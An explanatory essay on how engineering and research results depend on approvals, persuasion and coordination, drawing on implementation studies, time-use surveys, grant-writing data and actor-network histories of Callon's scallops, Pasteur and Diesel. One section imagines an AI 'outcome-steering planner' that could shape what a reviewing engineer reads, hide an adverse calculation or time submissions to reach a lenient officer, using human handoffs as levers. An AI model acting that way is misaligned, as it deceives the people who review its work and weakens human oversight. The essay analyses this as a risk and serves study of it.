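# How technical success depends on people and institutions, and what follows for AI systems

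## How a technical result reaches the world through other people

Few technical results, whether bridge designs, mathematical proofs or computer programs, have much effect until people other than their makers act on them. Funders pay for the work, reviewers judge it, regulators issue permits, builders build and customers buy. Political scientists have studied part of this dependence since at least the 1970s as implementation, the work of putting a decision into practice. As AI systems take on engineering and research, it becomes important to know whether a system that is very good at technical work must also understand and influence the people around it, and whether those people limit what it can achieve.

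### A footbridge and the people it depends on

Suppose a designer has drawn a forty-metre steel footbridge to link a housing estate with a school across a river. The client, the town council, receives a concept drawing, a cost estimate and a page on why the crossing is worth having, and decides whether to fund it. If the council declines, the drawing is filed away and the people who would have worked on it next never see it.

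If the council agrees, it will want a licensed engineer to review the design. She receives the calculations and full drawings and decides whether to put her seal on them. Sealing them makes her legally responsible for the structure. If she refuses, the designer can correct whatever concerned her or try another engineer, but the town's permit office will not consider the scheme without a seal.

The permit office then receives the sealed drawings and studies of flood levels and wheelchair access. Its officers decide whether the scheme complies with the rules. If they refuse a permit, nobody may legally build until the designer changes the scheme or wins an appeal.

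Contractors receive the drawings, a specification and a draft contract, and decide whether to bid and at what price. If no firm bids, or the lowest bid exceeds the budget, the scheme goes back to the council. The winning firm's people on site also settle many details that the drawings leave open.

The residents come last, and although they cannot undo the bridge's construction, they decide each day whether to walk over it. If parents think the approach path is too dark and keep driving their children around by road, the town has paid for a bridge that does very little good.

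Real procedures tend to have more steps than this. For a new highway structure, Warwickshire County Council, in England, starts with early consultation on the planning application. The parties then agree who is responsible for design, construction and later ownership, and an "approval in principle" settles the structural form, materials and technical standards. Certificates for the detailed design and for an independent check of it come next. Before the highway authority takes over the finished structure, someone must certify that the works comply with what the parties agreed.

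Guidance from another English county, Essex Highways' *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures Guidance for Applicants*, describes the first technical stage in more detail. The applicant and the approving body agree the structure's form, its main details, the traffic loads it must bear and the category of check for its design. The applicant must also name one coordinator, and the approving body expects to deal only with that person. A design certificate and a check certificate follow, which the applicant may combine in some circumstances (Essex Highways, 2021). Even the narrowly technical part of the approval therefore involves a series of agreements between identifiable people.

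### Technical quality and technical success

The footbridge shows the difference between technical quality and technical success, which people often speak of as one thing. *Technical quality* is how well a piece of work does its job, whether or not anyone accepts it. The design has high technical quality if the bridge would carry the crowd, survive the flood and last for decades at a reasonable cost. *Technical success* means that people accept the work and build or adopt it, and that it does its job in the world. The design may have high technical quality, but it has no technical success while it is only a drawing in the council's file.

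Even a well-built structure can fail to serve its purpose if the project it depends on ends. In 2019, builders in Bristol completed a £3 million footbridge that the city had ordered to give access to a planned arena. The arena project had ended the year before, and a fence closed off the bridge's western entrance.

Systems analysis, the field that applies scientific methods to public problems, makes a similar distinction. In *Pitfalls of Analysis*, Majone and Quade (1980) divide the tests of a study into internal criteria, which concern its technical competence, and external criteria, which concern its effect on policy. Many good studies have had no visible influence, while technically poor ones have occasionally done a great deal to focus public attention. Majone and Quade observe that analysts with scientific training tend to assume that competence will guarantee effect, which leaves these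 cases unexplained. Even so, they do not treat effect as the only thing worth measuring, because a professional's work affects the final outcome only indirectly, through many factors beyond the professional's control or foresight. A bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of bad work.

Two more terms describe the path from quality to success. A *gate* is a point where work cannot continue unless a particular person or institution agrees. The council, the engineer, the permit office and the contractor each hold one. The residents do not, because the bridge can stand without their agreement, though their behaviour still decides whether it succeeds. A *handoff* is a point where one party passes work to another, who decides what happens next. In the footbridge case every gate involves a handoff, but some handoffs are not gates. When the contractor's foreman receives a drawing that does not specify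 the grip of the deck surface, his decision affects how slippery the bridge is in wet weather for thirty years, but the work does not require his consent to continue.

### Predicting people and affecting them

Anyone who wants the footbridge built has reason to anticipate how these people will respond. A *model of a person* is any internal basis for such predictions, from a fixed rule to a detailed picture of an individual. "The permit office rejects ramps steeper than one in twenty" is a model, and a designer may use it without thinking about the officer at all. A more detailed model might include the fact that this particular officer dealt with a fatal fall on an icy ramp two winters ago and will ask about drainage before anything else. The definition is deliberately wide, so the claim that technical work "requires a model of people" can be trivially true if a fixed rule is enough, but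 far from obvious if it means a detailed picture.

The richer models often contain information about people's interests and attention. In a chapter of the volume by Majone and Quade, Eugene Bardach treats it as an axiom that no person or organisation will supply what a programme needs unless it is in their interest to do so. He warns policy designers that their scheme will almost surely matter less to others than to themselves. The footbridge's designer may have spent a year on it, but the permit officer has many other files to deal with.

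*Influence* here means any effect on a person's decision, including the effect of honest explanation. The calculations influence the engineer in this sense, as they should. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person instead of informing them. If the designer falsely tells the council that a grant expires on Friday, the designer has manipulated the council. If the grant really does expire on Friday, the council may feel just as hurried when the designer says so, but it has learned something true that bears on its decision.

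The boundary is harder to place when everything the designer states is true. Suppose one calculation shows an uncomfortable sway when a large school party crosses in step, and the designer leaves it out of the summary and puts it on page 212 of an appendix. Arnold Meltsner, another contributor to *Pitfalls of Analysis*, writes that analysts who believe their conclusions want to make them easier for the reader to accept, and so become prone to omit whatever does not fit. He himself includes the adverse example and admits the limits of the work, even though this makes the message somewhat less clear. One practical reason he gives is that a third party may find the missing evidence and use it to question the analyst's honesty. That reason would not apply where nobody is likely to look. By the definition above, burying the calculation is manipulation if it works by keeping the engineer from a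 fact that she would have weighed, even if she technically had the fact in her hands.

### How the chances multiply

A project that almost nobody opposes can still fail if it needs many separate approvals. The best-known account of this is Wildavsky and Pressman's *Implementation* (1973), a study of a United States federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. According to Bardach's summary, the agency announced in 1966 that it would spend over $23 million and create 3,000 jobs; three years later it had spent $4 million and created 68. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, stresses how favourable the conditions had looked, since money was available, local parties seemed well disposed and conflict appeared minimal. The project struggled because it needed so many approvals, or "clearances", from different participants. Wildavsky and Pressman calculated that even under near-ideal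 conditions the probability of success falls sharply as clearances accumulate.

The footbridge design has to pass four gates. If its chance of passing each one is 0.8, a number invented for illustration, and the decisions are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A flawless design has the same chance if the probabilities at the gates stay the same. In practice a better design will usually raise some of them, since an engineer is more likely to seal sound calculations than shaky ones. But that depends on her judgement of the design, which depends on what she receives and how well she can follow it.

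The result is sensitive to the assumptions. All the figures below are invented too.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of passing every gate |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent gates at 0.8 | 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |
| Ten independent gates at 0.8 | 0.8¹⁰ | 0.11 |
| Two of the four offices decide together, leaving three gates at 0.8 | 0.8³ | 0.51 |
| The first approval raises each later one to 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.95³ | 0.69 |
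| Each of four gates allows one resubmission, with the same odds | (1 − 0.2²)⁴ | 0.85 |

The overall chance of approval depends heavily on the assumption that the parties decide independently. If each party would approve the scheme with probability 0.8 but their decisions may be linked in any way, the overall chance can be anywhere from 0.2, if no two parties would ever refuse the same scheme, to 0.8, if they would always refuse the same ones. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, raised objections of this kind to the original model. He concluded that its apparent proof depended on its assumptions and computations, that its probability estimates had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of implementation. The footbridge figures deserve the same caution, because they show how separate agreements combine but not how often real bridges get built.

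However, Bardach points out that agreements decay. While some parties are being won over, an election or a rise in costs can lead others to withdraw their consent. A calculation that treats each gate as passed once and for all misses this. London's scheme for a planted footbridge over the Thames had planning permission and a signed construction contract by early 2016, but still lacked the rights to the land on either side of the river. A new mayor then announced that no more public money would go into it, two major donors withdrew, and the charity behind the scheme abandoned it in 2017 before building had begun. The project cost £53 million, £43 million of it public money.

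### Two kinds of AI designer

An AI system in the designer's place might take in a specification and produce a drawing, which its developers score for strength, weight and cost. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. Even if the system knew more about steel than any engineer, knowing that the permit officer worries about ice would not improve its score.

The other possible system is an *outcome-steering planner*, which chooses actions by predicting which will bring about a chosen result in the world. If that result is a footbridge in use, the officer's worry about ice is as relevant to its choices as the yield strength of the steel. It may add a drainage detail because the officer is right to want one. It may also prefer a familiar truss to a better arch because the truss will be approved faster, or submit the design in a week when a more lenient colleague is on duty. Human project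 managers routinely do some of these things. The two systems could be equally skilled at structural design, but their choices depend on different things. The distinction becomes less clear if developers score the drawing system by whether permit offices approve its drawings, because the score then depends on the officers' preferences as well as the loads.

The people on the path could matter as much to a planner as the design itself. Suppose that the bridge, once built, does its job with probability 0.9. With four gates at 0.8, the chance of technical success is about 0.37. Improving the design until it works with probability 0.99 raises that chance to 0.406, while raising a single gate from 0.8 to 0.9 instead gives 0.415. The planner gains the same amount whether it raises that gate by providing a clearer set of calculations or by hiding a set. Researchers have worked out formally when a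 planner gains by influencing a person on the way to its goal.

Whether a highly capable AI must model and influence such people to excel in a technical field depends largely on whether "excel" refers to the quality of the work or to its success. For the bridge to be built, somebody has to obtain the council's money and the engineer's seal, but a human colleague could do that while the AI works only on the drawing. A separate question is whether a system could become extremely good at the drawing without also acquiring a detailed understanding of the people who will receive it.

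The other question is whether the AI steers the outcome through the handoff itself. When the AI passes its drawings to the human engineer, the handoff may be a *firebreak*, where the AI's steering stops. She decides on the merits, and the system did not shape its work to influence her decision. Or the handoff may be a *lever*, through which the AI steers the outcome by affecting her decision. In that case, the planner foresaw her objection about sway and chose what she would read first so that she would not raise it. In either case, an observer in her office might see her read the drawings and reach for her seal. Placing people between an AI and the world limits what it can bring about if such handoffs are mostly firebreaks, but if they are mostly levers, each added person gives the AI another decision to influence.

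## How much of technical work is coordination and persuasion

The footbridge designer's week would include many calls, emails and meetings alongside the calculations. Counting them all as persuasion would overstate how much time engineers spend persuading, because most would not aim to change anyone's mind. When the designer asks the surveyor for the flood level, they exchange *information*. When they agree that the survey will finish before the steel order goes in, they fit their actions together, which is *coordination*. *Persuasion* is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or decides, as when the designer argues to the council that a wider deck is worth the money. One phone call can include all three.

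Persuasion usually requires more knowledge of other people than coordination does. A designer can agree on a date with a surveyor while knowing little about her except that she keeps appointments, but winning over a reluctant council usually requires a more detailed understanding of its members. Most researchers who measure working time do not separate coordination from persuasion. Their figures for "communication" combine both with the exchange of information, and leave out the persuasion that goes into written work.

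### What each kind of measurement counts

Researchers have measured the social part of work by recording how people spend their time, rating what each occupation requires, and estimating what employers pay for social skill.

Time studies use diaries, surveys or screen-logging software to count the hours workers spend on each activity, but these categories often reveal little about what workers did in those hours. Carol Tenopir, an information scientist who studied engineers in the United States and India, told The Institute (2007), a newspaper of the engineering society IEEE, that people in US meetings often already had the information because it had come with the meeting notice. Attendees did other things, such as email or their regular work, in 46% of the US meetings and 20% of the Indian ones. A diary would probably record all of this as meeting time. *Communication patterns of engineers*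 (Tenopir and King, 2004) treats the time engineers spend communicating separately from the channels they use.

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rates how important various skills are to each job. It rates coordination, persuasion, negotiation and "social perceptiveness" (noticing how others react and understanding why) separately, which makes it better suited to this question than most time studies. However, the ratings don't measure how many hours people spend using each skill, and each rating covers a whole occupation, including both engineers who check bolts and engineers who write bids.

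The best-known wage study, David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that need much mathematics but less social interaction, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew particularly strongly in jobs that need both mathematics and social interaction. Deming also used long-running surveys to compare two generations of young Americans, and found that social skills brought a much greater return in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s.

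Deming's explanation is about coordination. In his model, workers are better at some tasks than at others and gain by trading tasks. Trading takes effort, because people must divide the work and fit the pieces together, and social skill reduces that effort. The model does not require persuasion. But to measure how social an occupation is, Deming averages its O*NET ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness, so his results cannot show which of these skills employers pay for. Wages may also reward skills that help one worker at another's expense. For example, an engineer who persuades others to credit her with a colleague's design may earn more without improving the design.

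### Engineers and software developers

James Trevelyan, an engineer who studies how other engineers work, thinks universities teach a misleading picture of the job. In *Mind the Gaps* (2010), he argues that engineering courses rest on a model of technical problem-solving and design that cannot explain how much time engineers spend with other people. In an earlier article, published by the University of Western Australia (2008), he describes two threads of engineering practice. Engineers predict how a solution will perform, which relies on engineering science, and then deliver a solution that matches the prediction, almost entirely through the work of artisans, labourers, contractors and suppliers. According to *Engineering practice as an emerging field of inquiry*, his later data on engineers in Australia and South-East Asia led him to conclude that technical coordination is essential to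 successful engineering.

This is a good reason to think that an engineer who cannot coordinate will often fail, but it does not show how much of the week goes to persuasion. An engineer may well use "managing the contractor" to describe both coordination, such as chasing a steel fabricator for late drawings, and persuasion, such as getting a foreman to re-lay a deck surface that he thinks is fine.

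In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) invited 6,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers in India and the United States to report how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over their last five working days. The 484 who responded in full, in June and July 2024, reported spending about 12% of their time on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing new systems and 5% on reviewing code. These seem to be medians for each activity, so adding them would be misleading. In an ideal week, the developers would have spent about 20% of their time on coding and 15% on design.

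The survey does not support the conclusion that developers talk more than they program. The gap is one percentage point, only 8% of those invited responded, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security campaign that may have changed how developers spent the week. Programming also usually includes debugging, testing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), which the survey lists separately. Social work is also split across categories, including mentoring, customer support and task management, and a developer who reviews a colleague's code may have to persuade the colleague to rewrite it.

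Logging software avoids some of the problems of memory. Meyer, Barton and colleagues, in *The Work Life of Developers*, recorded the active window every ten seconds on the computers of 20 developers at four companies, for an average of 11 working days. Outside meetings, the developers switched activities after less than two minutes on average, and few people could reconstruct a week like that from memory. But a developer who leaves the keyboard to talk to a colleague appears in the log only as idle. The researchers also asked every hour what people were working on, which helps fill that gap. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, relied on self-reports alone, 5,971 of them from Microsoft. According to a newsletter from DX, they gathered these over four months and asked about the previous workday, which at least limited how far back people had to remember.

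The older studies that Meyer, Barton and colleagues review differ widely on how developers spend their time. Perry and colleagues found that developers spent by far the most time coding, while Singer and colleagues found that they spent most of it searching for information and reading documentation and source code. Goncalves and colleagues put collaboration at 45% and seeking information at 32%. Differences between workplaces could explain some of this, and so could differences in how the studies categorize activities. A developer who asks a colleague where a function is stored is both collaborating and seeking information, and researchers have to choose which category to count that time under.

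Less evidence is available on how AI tools have changed the mix. In the Microsoft survey, 83.7% of those who used AI tools daily described their week as productive, and the share was lower among less frequent users. That may only mean that people whose work suits the tools use them more. Of 242 answers about which tasks developers would like to see automated, 82 mentioned documentation and 33 mentioned communication. For communication, developers wanted things like summaries of long email threads, meeting notes and answers to technical questions that colleagues keep asking. These are mostly information tasks, with some coordination, and they don't include arguing for a design.

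A single survey from 2024 cannot show a change over time, and a change in percentages could mislead. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week, with 12 on coding and 8 in meetings. If an AI tool halves her coding time and she works 6 fewer hours, meetings rise from 20% to almost 24% of her week, even though she still spends 8 hours in them. Studies of output and code review after firms adopt AI tools are a better guide to where the saved hours go.

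### What scientists spend on applications

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US federal agencies and research institutions, has repeatedly surveyed scientists who hold federal grants. In 2018, respondents estimated that about 44% of their research time on these projects went to meeting requirements instead of doing research, compared with about 42% in 2005 and 2012. This includes time spent on proposals, progress reports, and safety and ethics paperwork, so the figure reflects administration much more than persuasion.

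Grant applications are closer to persuasion, since their purpose is to get a funder to pay. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 285 researchers who had submitted 632 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, counting everyone on the research team, and a resubmission took 28. The estimated total for all 3,727 proposals in that round was about 550 working years, and 21% of proposals were successful.

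These figures depend on memory, which can be wrong. In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, one researcher describes logging 80 to 100 hours per proposal and being surprised by the total. The researcher had also believed that resubmissions were quicker, but the logged hours barely differed. One person's log cannot overturn a survey, but it casts some doubt on the ten days that the Australians thought they had saved.

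The hours also depend on what the funder asks for. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme in which applicants reported spending about seven days on each proposal, for grants of roughly AU$70,000. But shorter forms do not always save time overall. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reported on a study which estimated that applicants to the National Health and Medical Research Council spent 614 working years on proposals in 2014, after the council simplified its process, compared with 574 in 2012. Applicants competing for the same money may spend the time they save on another draft.

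### A worked example of recoding

In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants to two UK research councils and asked which parts of a proposal took the time, a question Herbert and colleagues had not asked. The 448 applicants who answered the main survey, 9% of those contacted, spent a median of 15 days on an application. Lead investigators spent 25 days and co-investigators 6.

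The table below uses the shares that Pollitt and colleagues report, with each task coded in two illustrative ways. The narrow coding counts a task as persuasion only if it consists mainly of gathering support, and the broad coding also counts any document meant mainly to convince the funder.

| Task | Share of time | Narrow coding | Broad coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the case for support | 30% | Technical | Persuasion |
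| Background reading and preliminary analysis | 14% | Technical | Technical |
| Developing the research design | 14% | Technical | Technical |
| Budget and internal sign-off | 9% | Coordination | Coordination |
| Justifying resources, data plans and similar documents | 9% | Information | Persuasion |
| Letters of support | 4% | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| Everything else, including the funder's rules and talks with partners | About 20% | Information and coordination | Information and coordination |
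| **Total persuasion** | | **4%** | **43%** |

The two columns describe the same behaviour by applicants. Most of the gap between them comes from how they code the case for support, the document that sets out the proposed research and why it deserves money. Both codings are defensible. About 80% of applicants said that preparing an application helped to advance or fine-tune their thinking, which suggests that writing the case is partly research, but they would be unlikely to write it in that form if no reviewer were going to read it. Splitting the time spent on the case equally between technical work and persuasion, and leaving the rest of the narrow coding unchanged, gives 19%. Someone who coded by ultimate purpose could count the whole application as persuasion, including the data analysis.

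### The claim that a quarter of GDP is persuasion

The best-known estimate of this kind has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In *One quarter of GDP is persuasion*, McCloskey and Klamer (1995) took official US figures for the number of people in each occupation, multiplied each by the share of that occupation's work that consists of persuasion (1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25), and added up the results. Antioch's *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century* reproduces the calculation for 1993, which gives the equivalent of 31.33 million full-time persuaders out of 119.31 million workers, or 26.26%.

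McCloskey (2007) makes clear in *How to Buy, Sell, Make, Manage, Produce, Transact, Consume with Words* that the weights are guesses. She means to count only persuasion, not information or orders, and suggests that in-depth interviews, or riding along in police cars and listening, could improve the estimates. Lawyers and judges get a weight of 1, although judges mostly listen to other people's persuasion. The 1993 table gives natural scientists 0.25 but omits engineers and programmers, which amounts to giving them zero, so we can't use it to estimate how much persuasion there is in engineering.

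Managers, salespeople and teachers, each weighted at 0.75, make up about 77% of the 1993 total. Changing their weight to 0.5 lowers the national figure to about 19.5%, and changing it to 1 raises it to about 33%. McCloskey ran a smaller test of this sort on data for 2005. Her count came to about a quarter of employment, but rose to 28.4% when she used the earlier work's weights of 0.5 for police and health workers and 0.75 for educators.

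Antioch's update used the original weights where it could and put persuasion's share at 29.11% for 2003 and 30.01% for 2009. Both figures are higher than the one for 1993, but the Census Bureau had revised its categories in the meantime, and Antioch had to choose weights for some new ones. He considers 2003 and 2009 the better comparison, and between those years the share rose by less than one percentage point. McCloskey, using different weights, found no increase by 2005.

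Converting a share of jobs into a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, also requires assumptions. Antioch multiplies his 30% by labour's share of US income, about 60%, to get 18%. He then supposes that a fifth to a quarter of the income from capital also represents persuasion, which adds 8 to 10 percentage points. McCloskey works from the production side, guessing a percentage for each industry, and gets about 17%. Persuasion seems to be a large part of a modern economy, but "one quarter" is more precise than the method allows.

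### Why hours do not measure importance

Hours spent on persuasion, even if counted perfectly, don't measure how much it contributes to technical success. Suppose a footbridge takes 400 hours of design work and one hour in front of the council. If the council would fund it with probability 0.8 after a clear presentation and 0.4 after a muddled one, presenting clearly doubles the project's chance of success, provided the odds of passing later stages stay the same. Yet the presentation takes only about 0.25% of the total hours. A weekly progress meeting, by contrast, may take fifty hours over the year without changing what anyone does.

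Time studies cannot show what an hour of work contributes, because they do not observe what would have happened without it. The grant surveys at least let us compare people who spent more time with people who spent less. In Herbert and colleagues' sample, ten extra days of the lead researcher's time were associated with a chance of success 0.91 times as high (plausible range 0.78 to 1.04), so extra time brought no visible benefit. *Can't We Do Better?* reports a similar result from Ted and Courtney von Hippel's survey of psychologists and astronomers. They found no relation between the hours spent on a proposal and whether it won funding, although academics who wrote more proposals received more money.

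These comparisons are observational. Researchers with weaker ideas may need longer to make them presentable, which could hide a real benefit of the extra days. Pollitt and colleagues found that winning applicants had spent a median of 19.5 days and rejected ones 16, but the relation reversed once they adjusted for other differences such as experience. A low return on the last ten days also does not imply a low return on the first ten, because researchers cannot get funding without submitting a proposal.

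An outcome-steering planner could therefore have a strong reason to influence the council even if persuasion filled only one hour in four hundred.

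## How researchers and inventors win the support they need

Sociologists and historians of technology have studied how designers win support by following single projects from the first idea to adoption or collapse. This gives a closer view than a time diary, which can record the hour a designer spends in front of a council but not how the designer wins the vote. Several of these studies come from actor-network theory, a school that Michel Callon and Bruno Latour helped to found in Paris in the 1980s. They describe a project as a network of ties between people, institutions and things, which its makers have to build and maintain. *Translation* means restating what others want so that the project becomes the way to get it. *Enrolment* means getting others to accept the roles that the project depends on.

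### Scallops in St Brieuc Bay

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, follows three French marine biologists who had seen intensive scallop farming in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae attached to these and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then spread the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. In France, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the stock at Brest. The catch in St Brieuc Bay was falling more slowly, partly because the boats there stayed in port for half the year. Buyers preferred scallops with their coral (the orange roe), which scallops in the bay lose in spring and summer.

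Callon divides the biologists' campaign into four steps, which could overlap. In *problematisation*, they defined a problem so that other people would need them to solve it. The French scallop species differed from the Japanese one, and nobody knew whether its larvae would attach themselves to anything, since fishermen had only ever seen adults in their dredges. The biologists argued that fishermen needed the answer to protect their long-term income, other scientists needed it to advance their knowledge, and the scallops would die out without it. Callon calls something that others must pass through to reach their goals an *obligatory passage point*. The biologists were trying to create one and control it.

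*Interessement* means putting something between a possible ally and whatever might draw it away. The biologists did this for the larvae with a line of fine-netted bags that kept starfish out and stopped the currents from carrying the young scallops off. They held a series of meetings with the fishermen's representatives, where they showed graphs of the shrinking stock and described the Japanese results. They approached their scientific colleagues through conferences and publications, with a literature review showing that almost nobody had studied the animal.

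The larvae took longest to enrol. More of them attached in the inner parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the sea floor. They let go when something disturbed the lines, and they developed more slowly on straw or broom, which stopped water from circulating. The biologists' scientific colleagues accepted the results on condition that the biologists credit earlier work that had predicted them. The fishermen's representatives were ready to accept whatever the specialists concluded, without bargaining.

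In *mobilisation*, a few individuals come to stand for many. The three biologists counted about a hundred larvae, graphed the counts, and presented the graphs in Brest in November 1974 as evidence about the whole species. A few delegates spoke for all the fishermen of the bay, and the scientists who came to the meeting spoke for their discipline. The biologists could now claim to speak for all these groups.

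When the biologists repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. The biologists blamed water temperature, currents, predators and disease, though the early attachments may have been accidental. The scallops from the first successful season lay in an area protected by a concrete belt, but one Christmas Eve, when prices were at their highest, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them. Scientific colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations paying for the work all became sceptical. Callon's account ends with the biologists redesigning their equipment and beginning a large campaign to educate the fishermen.

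Counting approvals, as Wildavsky and Pressman did in Oakland, would not have predicted the Christmas Eve raid, because the biologists had the delegates' consent. But the delegates could not bind the fishermen, and the biologists had never tried to convince them as a whole. Someone who understands a gatekeeper, but not the people the gatekeeper claims to represent, can therefore win approval and still lose the project. We can't tell from one case whether more time with the fishermen would have prevented the raid, but it would not have filled the collectors.

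### The dispute over treating things as actors

Callon deliberately describes scallop larvae in the same terms as people. The biologists "negotiate" with the larvae, and when the collectors are found empty, he calls the scallops "dissidents". He is following a rule he calls generalised symmetry, which requires an observer to describe the technical and social sides of a dispute in the same vocabulary. He thought sociologists of science had treated facts about nature as open to question while taking their own facts about society for granted.

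Two other sociologists of science, Collins and Yearley (1992), attacked this approach in *Epistemological chicken*. They argued that a sociologist who gives scallops a part in the story has to learn from biologists what the scallops did, and so ends up repeating the scientists' own account of nature, which this branch of sociology had set out to examine. In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) described this as an accusation of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They replied that Collins and Yearley had created the difficulty themselves, and that the actor-network programme was the only way out. In their view, scientists and engineers draw the line between nature and society in the course of their work, so an analyst should not assume it at the start.

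Describing larvae and people in the same terms may have merits as a method for sociology, but it hides a difference that matters to the question of influence. Callon's list of ways to enrol actors runs from physical violence (against the predators) through seduction and bargaining to consent without discussion. Moving a collector to calmer water and showing a delegate a graph may both produce cooperation, but the graph can inform or mislead the delegate, while a larva has no beliefs about the project to correct or exploit. The biologists needed both the larvae and the fishermen to behave as planned, but that doesn't mean they won them over in the same way.

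### Pasteur, the farmers and the vets

Unlike the scallop biologists, Louis Pasteur kept most of his allies, and *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (Latour, 1999) uses his work on anthrax to explain how. By 1881 farmers, vets and hygienists (campaigners for public health) were closely following the work in Pasteur's Paris laboratory, which would have seemed irrelevant to them a few years earlier. Anthrax killed farm animals in a pattern that seemed to depend on the soil, the weather and the particular farm. The vets who knew these local details distrusted any theory that blamed a single cause.

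Pasteur first set up a makeshift laboratory on a farm. He and his assistants learned from the vets how outbreaks behaved and tried to explain each feature by the anthrax bacillus. For example, farmers knew that a field could become deadly again after many years. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch had shown that the bacillus forms a dormant spore, which explained why this happened.

Pasteur then took the bacillus back to Paris, grew it in pure form and started outbreaks at will among laboratory animals. This might still have remained a curiosity, because a single microbe did not explain why the disease was sometimes severe and sometimes mild. Researchers in his laboratory then learned to weaken microbes. Exposure to oxygen made chicken cholera less virulent, and chickens given the weakened form resisted the full-strength one. This particularly impressed the hygienists, who had long struggled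 to explain why epidemics grew and faded and now saw someone deliberately vary the strength of a disease.

The agricultural societies sponsored a public trial of the anthrax vaccine at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort. Pasteur's group negotiated details with them, such as the number of inoculations and who would be umpire. The farm had to follow enough of the laboratory's procedures for the vaccine to work, but the societies also had to accept that the result applied to farms. Pasteur predicted that by the end of May the vaccinated animals would be alive and the untreated ones dead. The press came three times and saw the prediction come true. Latour calls the trial a staging because Pasteur had already rehearsed it many times in his laboratory. Free doses then went to farms across France with rules on cleanliness, timing and record-keeping, and official statisticians charted the decline of anthrax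 wherever the vaccine was used.

Latour concludes that these groups' interest in the laboratory was a consequence of Pasteur's efforts, not their cause. That seems right about their interest in microbiology, but farmers presumably wanted fewer dead animals before they had heard of Pasteur. He gave them a reason to think a laboratory could help. They would probably have stopped thinking so if the vaccinated sheep at Pouilly-le-Fort had died. The vaccine did fail when people changed how they applied it, and Pasteur got into bitter disputes, including one with Italian scientists. Each time, he checked whether the users had followed his laboratory's instructions. He had won enough support to get the vaccine to them, but that support could not make it work under the wrong conditions.

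### How a claim changes as others take it up

Many French physicians remained unimpressed by Pasteur until 1894. Vaccines prevented illness, and so took away some of their business. They became interested when Pasteur's followers developed a diphtheria serum that physicians could use to cure patients. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) argues that Pasteur's group was now offering the physicians something different, so they had not simply given in to a good idea they had resisted. Latour prefers a model of *translation*, in which an idea moves only when people take it up, and often changes as they do. He contrasts it with the *diffusion* model, in which a finished idea spreads under its own power unless backward people slow it down.

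A new claim or machine goes nowhere unless other people take it up, but they may alter it beyond recognition. Rudolf Diesel faced both problems. He began with a book and a patent for an ideal engine based on Sadi Carnot's thermodynamics, in which fuel would ignite without a rise in temperature. He convinced the physicist Lord Kelvin, and the engineering firms MAN and Krupp were interested enough to help. During four years of work with MAN's engineers and machine tools, Diesel found that mixing air and fuel in a fraction of a second required compressed air, which required large pumps. The engine became big and expensive, and he abandoned the principle of constant temperature.

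Diesel presented his engine to the public in June 1897 and sold licences, promising refunds to dissatisfied buyers. The engines stalled and broke down in the licensees' workshops, and one firm after another asked for its money back. Diesel went bankrupt and had a nervous breakdown. A few engineers at MAN carried on without him. Their engine ran in a match factory by day, and they overhauled it every night. By about 1908, when the patent expired, MAN could sell a reliable engine. At a meeting of German naval architects in 1912, Diesel maintained that others had merely developed his invention. Several colleagues replied that the working engine had little to do with his patent, and that most of the credit belonged to the hundreds of engineers who had turned an unworkable idea into a product.

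Latour describes several ways of recruiting people despite this dilemma. The easiest is to serve a purpose they already have. When the anthropologist Franz Boas was arguing against eugenicists who attributed human behaviour to biology, Margaret Mead's report on adolescent girls in Samoa gave him a counterexample. Each time he and his allies used the report, they made it better established. The danger is that supporters may believe more than the evidence shows. In Berlin in 1890, Koch alluded to a possible vaccine against tuberculosis, and an excited audience believed he already had one. According to Latour, Koch did not dare to correct them. Patients flocked to the city for injections and were bitterly disappointed.

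An inventor can also persuade people that supporting his research first will help them reach their own goal. Early in the twentieth century, the steel in new battleships made their magnetic compasses unreliable. Elmer Sperry had not yet built a finished gyrocompass, which would not depend on magnetism, but he persuaded the navy that it could steer its ships accurately again if it first paid for his research. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the funder is patient. MAN's managers began to worry about Diesel after a few years, while medical foundations kept paying for Ernest Lawrence's huge particle accelerators at Berkeley because he presented them as sources of radiation for treating cancer.

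Other methods change what people think their goal requires. When the physicist Leo Szilard first proposed an atomic weapon to American generals, they thought it would take too long to be useful in the war. He asked how they would win with older weapons if Germany built the bomb first. Another of Latour's examples shows how researchers can keep their supporters from noticing a detour. A company's directors wanted more efficient cars. Their researchers convinced them that this required fuel cells, that fuel cells required an understanding of electrodes, and that electrodes were so complex that the research should start with a single pore. The directors ended up paying for research on one pore while believing that they were taking the direct route to a better car.

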